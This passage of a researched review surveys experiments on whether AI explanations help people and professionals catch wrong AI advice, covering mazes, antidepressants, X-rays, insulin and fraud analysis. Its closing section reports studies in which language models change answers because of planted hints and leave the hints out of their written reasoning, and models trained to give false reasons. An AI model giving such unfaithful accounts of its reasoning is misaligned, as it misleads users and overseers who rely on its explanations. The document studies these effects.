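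On the beer reviews and the LSAT, this overall effect was small because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two larger effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by the researchers did not solve this problem. On the LSAT, when the AI chose the wrong option, participants read a short argument for that option, which a person had written to sound reasonable.

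Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people judged these reviews correctly without help. After seeing the AI make obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to rely on it less, and many reported ignoring it. This suggests that an explanation is less likely to mislead people who already know the answer.

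The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low, to make people more cautious. Participants agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI had correctly judged 18 of the 25 reviews in the low-confidence half of each set, so a user who became equally more doubtful about all 25 would lose more right answers than she gained.

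### Why people accept wrong advice

One possible reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content. Eiband and colleagues reported in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) that explanations with no useful content can increase trust. Training in AI does not necessarily prevent this. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues had people with and without an AI background watch robots explain their actions in words or in numbers. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, though for different reasons.

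Another possible reason is that checking an explanation takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that push people to think before they accept advice. One makes the user wait before seeing the AI's explanation. According to the summary in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for any company that wants people to choose its software.

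In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju of Delft University of Technology had participants debug an AI system, on the theory that looking for its weaknesses would teach them when to trust it. Afterwards, participants relied on the system less, but were no better at judging when they should. The researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it.

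*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a third account, that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at an answer, which seldom settles whether the answer is right. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights an opening line that praises the special effects. The line is positive, and it may be what the model relied on, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, the user has to read the whole review, as she would have done without the AI.

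Fok and Weld describe two ways such an explanation fails. The AI may be wrong for a credible reason, as with the film review, so the user doesn't notice the error. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a user who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time.

Fok and Weld support their account with a list of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, including Bansal's, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were known. But the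 account also makes testable predictions. For example, when people must decide which of three maze exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because another exit might be nearer. Showing the shortest routes to all three should help.

Their account also implies that no explanation can help users with some tasks. For example, nobody can verify today whether a borrower will default next year or a defendant will be arrested again, because the outcome depends partly on events that neither the user nor the model has information about.

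People may also overestimate how well they understand a model. Chromik and colleagues, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of individual predictions and asked how well they understood the model. Their confidence fell when the researchers tested their understanding. Such overconfidence could lead people to trust advice they can't evaluate. It cannot be the only problem, however, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants understood the clear model well enough to predict its output and still missed its mistakes.

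These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If people mainly respond to the presence of an explanation, then any explanation should increase overreliance, even a tedious one. If they respond mainly to the effort of checking, overreliance should fall when checking becomes easier or when a right answer is worth more.

### Mazes and similar cases

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of effort in five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to decide which of four possible exits a maze's starting point led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so participants could catch the mistake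 by following the path. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 cells.

In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. A small maze is easy to solve, so checking the AI's path saves little work. Large mazes are slow to solve, but following the highlighted path is still fairly quick. In these mazes, people who saw the path accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the suggestion. They were also more accurate, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

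Other participants received the same path as a written list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). The list contains all the information in the highlighted path, but checking it means tracing dozens of moves by hand. In both the medium and the large mazes, people with the written directions accepted more wrong advice than people with the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation. This counts against the idea that simply being given an explanation makes people compliant, at least when the explanation is as unappealing as this one.

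Participants also accepted less wrong advice in the large mazes when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In a further study, people could give up some of their pay for solving a maze to see an explanation along with the AI's suggestion. They gave up about 17 credits more, out of 100, for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. These results suggest that overreliance is at least partly a choice about where to put effort, and that designers can influence that choice.

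One version of the explanation removed overreliance. When the AI's path crossed a wall, the rest of the path turned blue, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted any wrong advice. The result has limited practical use because the researchers knew when the AI was wrong and used the colour to mark its errors. A real system that could detect its own errors that reliably would correct its answer instead.

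The second success came from showing people similar examples from the training data, which do not describe the model's reasoning. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked each of 26 people either to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or to work out someone's profession from a short biography. Participants judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases in a different order with the AI's answer and an explanation. For half the cases, the explanation was a feature attribution from LIME. For the other half, it was two similar people from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right on ten of the 16 cases.

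With the similar cases, participants answered correctly about 71% of the time on both tasks, better than the AI and better than they had done alone (about 60%). With LIME, they scored 61% on incomes and 64% on biographies.

| Explanation | AI's answer | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Right | 65 | 48 | 56 |
| LIME | Wrong | 39 | 14 | 7 |
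| Similar cases | Right | 65 | 47 | 59 |
| Similar cases | Wrong | 39 | 18 | 15 |

With LIME, participants made eight more correct decisions when the AI was right and seven fewer when it was wrong, much as in Bansal's experiment. With similar cases as explanations, they made twelve more when the AI was right and only three fewer when it was wrong.

The similar cases helped most when they showed participants that the AI had been wrong about both of them. This happened in 23 decisions across the two tasks. The AI's advice was wrong in all 23, and participants answered correctly in 20. When thinking aloud, many participants also compared the details of the cases. One changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after noticing that the person in a similar case belonged to the same organization.

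LIME's highlighting, by contrast, drew some people's attention away from the biography. One participant complained that it made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading. In several cases, people whose own answer had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer because they could find nothing wrong with its explanation or could not understand it. These observations fit Poursabzi-Sangdeh's suspicion about information overload.

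Chen's experiment calls for more caution than the maze experiments. It had few participants, and the researchers call the numbers exploratory. Most participants worked in technology or research and knew machine learning well, so they weren't typical lay people. Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can compare the two explanations but can't show that similar cases are better than the AI's answer alone. Participants also judged every case a second time, which may itself have helped a little.

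In both experiments, the explanation gave people evidence about the answer that they could check for themselves: a wall across the path, or the true income of a similar person. The explanations' success did not depend on fidelity to a model's computation. The researchers simulated the AI in the maze experiment, so there was no computation for the highlighted path to reflect. In Chen's experiment, the software picked the two people closest to the case by a standard measure of distance, and the model may have used quite different patterns to make its prediction.

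This fits Fok and Weld's claim that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. It also explains how an approximate explanation can be harmless, or even useful, to an end-user. She does not need to know whether the explanation describes the model correctly if she can use it to check the answer. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, such as the apartment formula, may not help her notice a wrong answer if she can't use it that way.

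### Used cars and written explanations

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested explanations written by a recent language model. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs, technical details and advice from an AI system based on GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them, according to three independent automotive experts. Half the participants also read a short explanation from the AI giving reasons for its advice.

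With explanations, people accepted right advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The task has only two possible answers, so the accuracy formula from the first section applies. Without explanations, accuracy is

0.75 × 0.699 + 0.25 × 0.400 = 62.4%,

and with explanations it is

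0.75 × 0.746 + 0.25 × 0.377 = 65.4%.

The gain of about three percentage points is statistically significant by the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The explanations did not measurably improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. If the small drop in corrections is real, the explanations would do net harm wherever accepting wrong advice is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

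Both groups did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. Fok and Weld use this kind of case to criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts it as a mistake to accept advice that turns out to be wrong. They propose judging the user's strategy instead, by whether she follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. By that standard, the explanations improved participants' reliance, since most of them were relying on the AI too little. Telling them that the AI was right about three cars out of four might have helped more.

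Half the participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Participants still relied on the AI more when they saw the assessments agree. They accepted 80.0% of its right advice, compared with 70.8% among participants who weren't shown the assessments, but corrected only 25.0% of its wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Both assessments came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake.

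### Crowd workers, low stakes and planted errors

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In Bansal's study, the people who judged reviews earned an average of $3.35 for about 13 minutes' work, and only 35% of those who signed up for the LSAT task passed the screening questions and finished it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger reward reduces overreliance, so low pay may account for some of the overreliance in such studies. But inattention can't explain all of it. Chen's participants were well educated and talked through every decision on a video call with a researcher, yet they still got half as many incomes right when LIME accompanied wrong advice.

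Picking the wrong exit from a maze harms nobody. People who decide on loans or treatments have stronger reasons to check the AI's answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to such decisions. Greater care helps only if the explanation contains something people can check. They can check a highlighted path through a maze because the rules are simple and the walls are visible, but a list of the features that counted towards a loan refusal gives them nothing to check.

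The error rates are artificial as well, which can decide whether an explanation appears to succeed. Chen's income model was right 80.8% of the time on ordinary test data, not 62.5%. If participants accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy at the model's ordinary error rate would be

0.808 × 59/65 + 0.192 × 15/39 = 80.7%.

That is almost exactly what the model achieves alone, so the complementary performance would disappear. The similar cases would still beat LIME, which comes to 73.1% by the same calculation. These figures assume that people would behave the same way if the AI were wrong in one case out of five instead of three out of eight, but they might stop looking for mistakes if there were fewer to notice.

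## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors know far more about their work than crowd workers know about mazes or beer. They can often reach an answer without an AI system's help and can check its explanation against what they know about the disease, which might protect them from a convincing explanation of a wrong conclusion. In Bansal's experiment, highlights supporting a wrong answer did no harm on book reviews, which most people could judge correctly by themselves. But professionals also want help with decisions they find hard, such as which antidepressant will suit a patient. An explanation that fits their medical knowledge could then make wrong advice look right.

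### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, ran an experiment with 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read descriptions of 17 invented patients and chose a drug for each one. Five descriptions came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the output of a machine-learning model.

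Eight of the 12 recommendations were right, meaning that five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated the drug a best choice for that patient. The other four were for drugs they had rated poor. One of these was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which is less suitable for such patients according to guidelines. Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a best drug, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

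The recommendations came with one of three explanations or with none. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The third kind gave prescribing rules written by specialists, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice. The table gives their average scores with advice.

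| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice with a feature-based explanation lowered the score from 0.357 without advice to 0.262. This was the only combination of wrong advice and explanation that was significantly worse than no advice. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered the score to 0.298, which accounts for about 60% of the drop. The remaining 0.036 could easily be due to chance, as could the other differences between explanations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the explanation made the wrong advice more persuasive.

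The result is better evidence that explanations did not protect the clinicians. A list of true, medically relevant facts about a patient looks sensible next to almost any antidepressant, so it gives a psychiatrist little reason to doubt a bad one. Clinicians can at least check a drug against prescribing rules, and wrong advice did the least damage when they had them, though this too may be chance. The feature-based explanation also brought no benefit to offset the risk. When the advice was right, clinicians scored almost the same with the explanation (0.397) as without it (0.394).

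The clinicians did not seem to notice when the advice misled them. They were about as confident in their choices after wrong advice as after correct advice, and they rated the wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5). Overall, they scored 0.356 both with and without advice, although following every recommendation would have given them a score of 0.667.

### A biased model whose explanations showed the bias

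In the antidepressant experiment, nothing in the feature-based explanation revealed the mistake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians a better chance to spot such a mistake. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

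Participants judged two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The table gives the participants' diagnostic accuracy, calculated from the reported changes.

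| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (all participants) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only its predictions and by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations. The difference of about two points was not significant, and the data are compatible with the explanations having lowered accuracy by as much as 2.7 points or raised it by as much as 7.2. The explanations did no measurable harm, but they did not prevent the harm that the biased predictions caused.

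Yet the bias was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant things such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that clinicians need better tools to explain a model's decisions "in a way that they can understand".

Clinicians might not have understood the heat maps because a map can mark a patch of the chest, but it has no label saying "bone density". A clinician would have to work out that the model was responding to the bone and not to the lung behind it, remember that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from the patient's age. Cinà and colleagues conceded this difficulty with images when they defended explanations of health records. A developer with many maps might have noticed the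 pattern, but each clinician saw only three patients with the biased model. Even a clinician who understood the map perfectly would only have learned to ignore the prediction and diagnose the patient by herself, with an expected accuracy of about 73%.

### Doses in intensive care

Sometimes an explanation has no detectable effect on what professionals do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. For some patients, the doctor had no help. For others, the doctor saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose recommended by an AI system, or the AI's dose together with the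 features that most influenced the recommendation.

Nobody knows the best doses for sepsis, so the researchers measured how much the AI's advice changed the doctors' prescriptions, not whether it improved them. The recommendation alone changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation changed it by 85. Both changed the vasopressor dose by the same amount.

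The recommendation alone may already have persuaded the doctors as much as anything could. The explanations may also have been unconvincing, since several doctors said the listed features made no physiological sense. On average, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely she had followed the recommendations that came with explanations, which is another reason not to measure the value of explanations by asking people how useful they are.

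The same group then studied what doctors look at when the AI's advice is unsafe. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each doctor examined the patient and chose doses, then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen with four different explanations beside it, and could change the prescription. The researchers had made some of the recommendations unsafe.

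The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something) compared with 704 for safe advice. But almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a clear difference. One would expect a clear increase if doctors used the explanations to catch unsafe advice.

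These doctors may have recognized an unsafe dose by comparing it with the one they had just prescribed, without needing an explanation. Their final vasopressor doses were far from the unsafe recommendations and close to the safe ones, though an extreme recommendation is already further from any sensible dose. Nagendran and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. Doctors can also look at an explanation for a long time without being influenced by it.

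### Different clinicians, different reactions

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help some people and harm others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found signs of the second possibility. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first on their own, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both its predictions and explanations.

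The model worked like the bird-recognition network that Rudin described, and the explanation showed the clinicians which stored images it had matched. If the model estimated that a fetus was 30 weeks old, for example, the explanation was in effect that the fetus looked like another fetus of 30 weeks.

The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with predictions and 14.3 days with explanations. The last improvement was not significant, and practice could account for it, since everyone did the stages in the same order. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. However, they had not trained for this task, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

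Some clinicians did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. One agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image in both stages. One participant wrote that the explanations were "very confusing", and another wrote that they improved trust and understanding. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that explanations put people off when the model's method differs from their own.

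Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them were usually the ones whose estimates had improved. This conflicts with the intensive-care studies, although ten people are too few to settle the matter. The finding would also be hard to use in a hospital, because nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. Across the group, the explanations made people slightly more confident but no better at knowing when to rely on the model.

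### Sensible and shuffled explanations for insulin doses

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave doctors deliberately bad explanations to test whether they respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. Their AI system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. It explains each dose with a method related to SHAP that gives numbers to individual features and also to pairs of features, such as a past insulin dose and the blood sugar that followed it.

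The researchers had first adjusted the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. The software chooses its numbers by making this total as small as possible:

mismatch with the model's outputs + λ × conflict with medical rules.

A larger λ allows a greater loss of fidelity to satisfy the rules. In one case, a patient's insulin had been halved the day before and his blood sugar had then risen. The original explanation listed this combination as lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. After the adjustment, it was listed as raising the dose.

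Three specialists judged 52.5% of the original explanation items to be fully correct and 74.3% of the adjusted ones. But they were judging plausibility, meaning whether the items made medical sense. If the model really did lower the dose for the wrong reason, the original explanation exposed that fault and the adjusted one hid it, while the model's recommendation stayed the same.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, and the researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units of insulin without help, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and the adjusted explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant on its own. The clinicians' confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

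For ten patients, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one. They shuffled the features and their numbers, and had experts check that the result did not happen to make sense. The AI's recommended dose did not change, but the benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially among junior clinicians. The clinicians must therefore have been reading the explanations. However, the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may be lower confidence, which is reasonable when an explanation makes no sense.

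With the shuffled explanations, He and colleagues tested what happens when advice comes with reasons that look bad. They did not test a wrong dose with reasons that look good, which is more dangerous for the patient. Their method of adjusting explanations could make this combination more common.

### Explanations that point to the disease

The clearest benefit to doctors appeared in an experiment where the explanation showed them where to look. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors a set of chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some of the doctors were radiologists and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. On some X-rays, an annotation marked where the suggested condition was visible. The researchers told participants that the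 advice came either from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist.

Annotations improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance, although the annotation seemed to help them considerably too on the hardest X-ray. Doctors who thought the advice came from an AI system did slightly better than those who thought it came from a colleague, so distrust of AI was not hurting their performance.

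Gaube's annotations marked the disease, while the explanations in Jabbour's experiment marked what had influenced the model. An emergency doctor can look at an annotated area and see whether there is a collapsed lung, much as Vasconcelos's participants could follow a highlighted path through a maze. The test by Rajpurkar's group showed that real heat maps are a poor substitute for such annotations.

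All the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was correct, so it can't show whether annotations make doctors more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The benefit is large enough to survive some overreliance, though. Suppose the gain is 5.7 percentage points and the AI is right 80% of the time. By the formula from the first section, annotations would still improve accuracy unless they increased the acceptance of wrong advice by more than

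0.8 × 5.7 / 0.2 = 23 percentage points.

That is a lot, though the limit would be lower for a hospital that fears missed disease more than needless scans.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) reports that heat maps helped specialists too. Factory workers inspecting products and radiologists reading chest X-rays both did better with an AI's predictions and heat maps than with its predictions alone. The evidence is visible in these tasks too. An inspector whose attention is drawn to a scratch can usually recognize it, even if the heat map doesn't accurately describe the model's computation.

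### Advice that was never wrong

Like Gaube's experiment, one by Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) included no wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, they asked 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose strep throat remotely, from a photograph of the throat and a list of symptoms. For the first four patients, the participants had the Centor score, a standard checklist that estimates the probability of strep throat. For the next four, they had an AI's diagnosis with one of three additions: figures on the AI's past performance, a chart showing how much features such as redness had contributed, or photographs of similar throats.

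Participants recognized only 10% of the infected patients with the Centor score and about 60% with the AI, whichever addition they saw. The AI was right about every patient, and nobody saw its diagnosis without one of the additions, so the experiment doesn't show how much any of them contributed. The comparison with the Centor score was also uneven. The AI labeled infected patients "positive", while the score gave them an 11–17% probability of infection, which would lead most people to answer "negative".

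Because the AI was always right, participants were right whenever they agreed with it. Those who saw similar throats agreed with it 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw feature contributions, so similar throats appear to be the better explanation. If the AI had diagnosed only 80% of patients correctly, and participants had accepted its wrong diagnoses as readily as its right ones, those who saw similar throats would still have been more accurate overall, by 65.6% to 57.8%. But similar throats would have been the more harmful explanation for patients the AI misdiagnosed, because participants who saw them would have been right about only 24% of those patients, compared with 37% for participants who saw feature contributions.

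Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that people may follow an AI when it errs. Participants who saw performance figures or feature contributions trusted the AI less than the Centor score. As a precaution, they recommended a laboratory test for 45% and 51% of the healthy patients, respectively, compared with 30% when they used the score. Such tests would catch some wrong diagnoses, but they also make remote appointments much less convenient.

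### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Other details of an experiment's design can matter just as much. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues studied three professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. The analysts judged real past transactions that a company's model had been unsure about. They first saw only the details of each transaction, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well, from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from decision trees.

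In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. This is the fraud study that Chen and Talwalkar described. In the new version, 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, down from half in 2021. The analysts could also pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they normally would. The researchers added two kinds of fake explanation, one that listed features at random and one that listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

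They also measured success in money. Wrongly approving a fraudulent order for $100 counted as a loss of $300, because the shop must refund the card's owner and may attract more fraud. Wrongly blocking a genuine order for $100 counted as a loss of $80, because the shop may lose the sale and the customer. The table gives the main results of both experiments.

| What the analysts saw | Correct, 2021 | Correct, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Seconds per decision, 2024 |
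|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same with random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same with irrelevant details | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

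In the 2021 experiment, the score seemed to make the analysts perform worse, and explanations seemed to reverse part of the decline. The 2024 paper describes this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. In the 2024 experiment, the score made the analysts faster and more often correct, and explanations did not improve their performance further. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down by about 15 seconds per transaction.

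Accuracy was a bad measure for this job because when only 15% of transactions are fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time. In the table, analysts were correct most often with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, although the revenue difference was not significant.

With real explanations, the analysts said "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone, although their decisions were no better. With fake explanations, they complained about the quality of the information but made much the same decisions. Unlike the junior clinicians given shuffled insulin explanations, they seem to have based their decisions on other information. Explanations that people disregard can't mislead them but still take time to read.

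Three analysts are a small sample, though they were all the company had for this work. They also saw SHAP first and the fake explanations last, so by the end they may have learned to skip unhelpful explanations, which would make SHAP look slower than it is. In a 2018 study of SHAP by Lundberg and others, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize that study because it did not test showing the model's prediction without the explanation. In interviews, the fraud analysts said that instead of a list of features, they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details of the transaction.

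### How much expertise protects

Nagendran and colleagues cite a radiology study in which specialists were considerably better than non-specialists at rejecting bad advice, though it still affected them. In another study they cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Knowledge of the particular task seems to matter more than years of experience. Among the intensive-care doctors, experience had little or no relationship with how closely they followed the AI.

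Explanations also appear to have the most influence on people who know the task least well. Annotations on X-rays helped emergency doctors more clearly than they helped radiologists. Junior clinicians gained the most from sensible explanations of insulin doses, but were also the most vulnerable to shuffled ones. A hospital that wants to use explanations to support inexperienced staff therefore faces a dilemma, because those staff are probably also the least able to recognize a bad explanation.

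It's less clear that expertise in AI helps. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The clinicians who were familiar with it were more confident and rated the advice as more useful, but they were less accurate. Two thirds of the recommendations were right, so ignoring them all was a poor strategy.

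Careless answers may explain this pattern. The experts had rated 24 drugs, and someone who picked one at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, which is close to 5%. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and gave each a $20 gift card, so some of the self-described experts may have clicked through the questions without thinking about them.

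## Experiments with explanations written by language models

When a radiologist asks a language model to explain its diagnosis, the model will reply with several fluent paragraphs. Unlike a heat map, this explanation comes from the same process as the diagnosis, in which the model predicts one word or piece of a word after another. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes such explanations as plausible narratives that fit the model's output rather than genuine insights into its reasoning.

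Unlike a list of features, a written explanation can cite a fact, connect it to the conclusion and show why another conclusion is less likely. A reader can follow the argument and may find a mistake in it. But a language model can also write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

### Reasons that the model leaves out

If a model explains its answer after giving it, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. It may still describe the computation that produced the answer, but nothing ensures that it does. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning first and uses that text as input for the answer. The reasoning can affect the answer, but so can anything in the prompt.

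Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so to test whether its explanations are faithful, they give it a reason they know about. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. In those cases the hint almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

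Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such hints lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%. The hints almost never appeared in the models' written reasoning, which gave other grounds for the wrong answers, many of which sounded sensible.

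Those models had not had long training in step-by-step reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic researchers repeated the test on two models that had, and reported the results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer because of a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

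These rates apply to two models from early 2025 and to hints in multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for the model to solve without written steps, those steps are more likely to affect the answer. The test also detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, since a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning.

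In the 2026 *Pando* experiments, false reasons did not help an auditor predict a model's decisions. The experiments don't show how often ordinary models give false reasons, because the researchers trained the models in the study to give them.

A user has no unhinted copy of the question for comparison. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models don't guarantee correct solutions, and that users have to use the written reasoning to help them decide whether to trust a solution. An unfaithful explanation may still help if it contains facts the user can verify. Experiments with readers can test whether it does.

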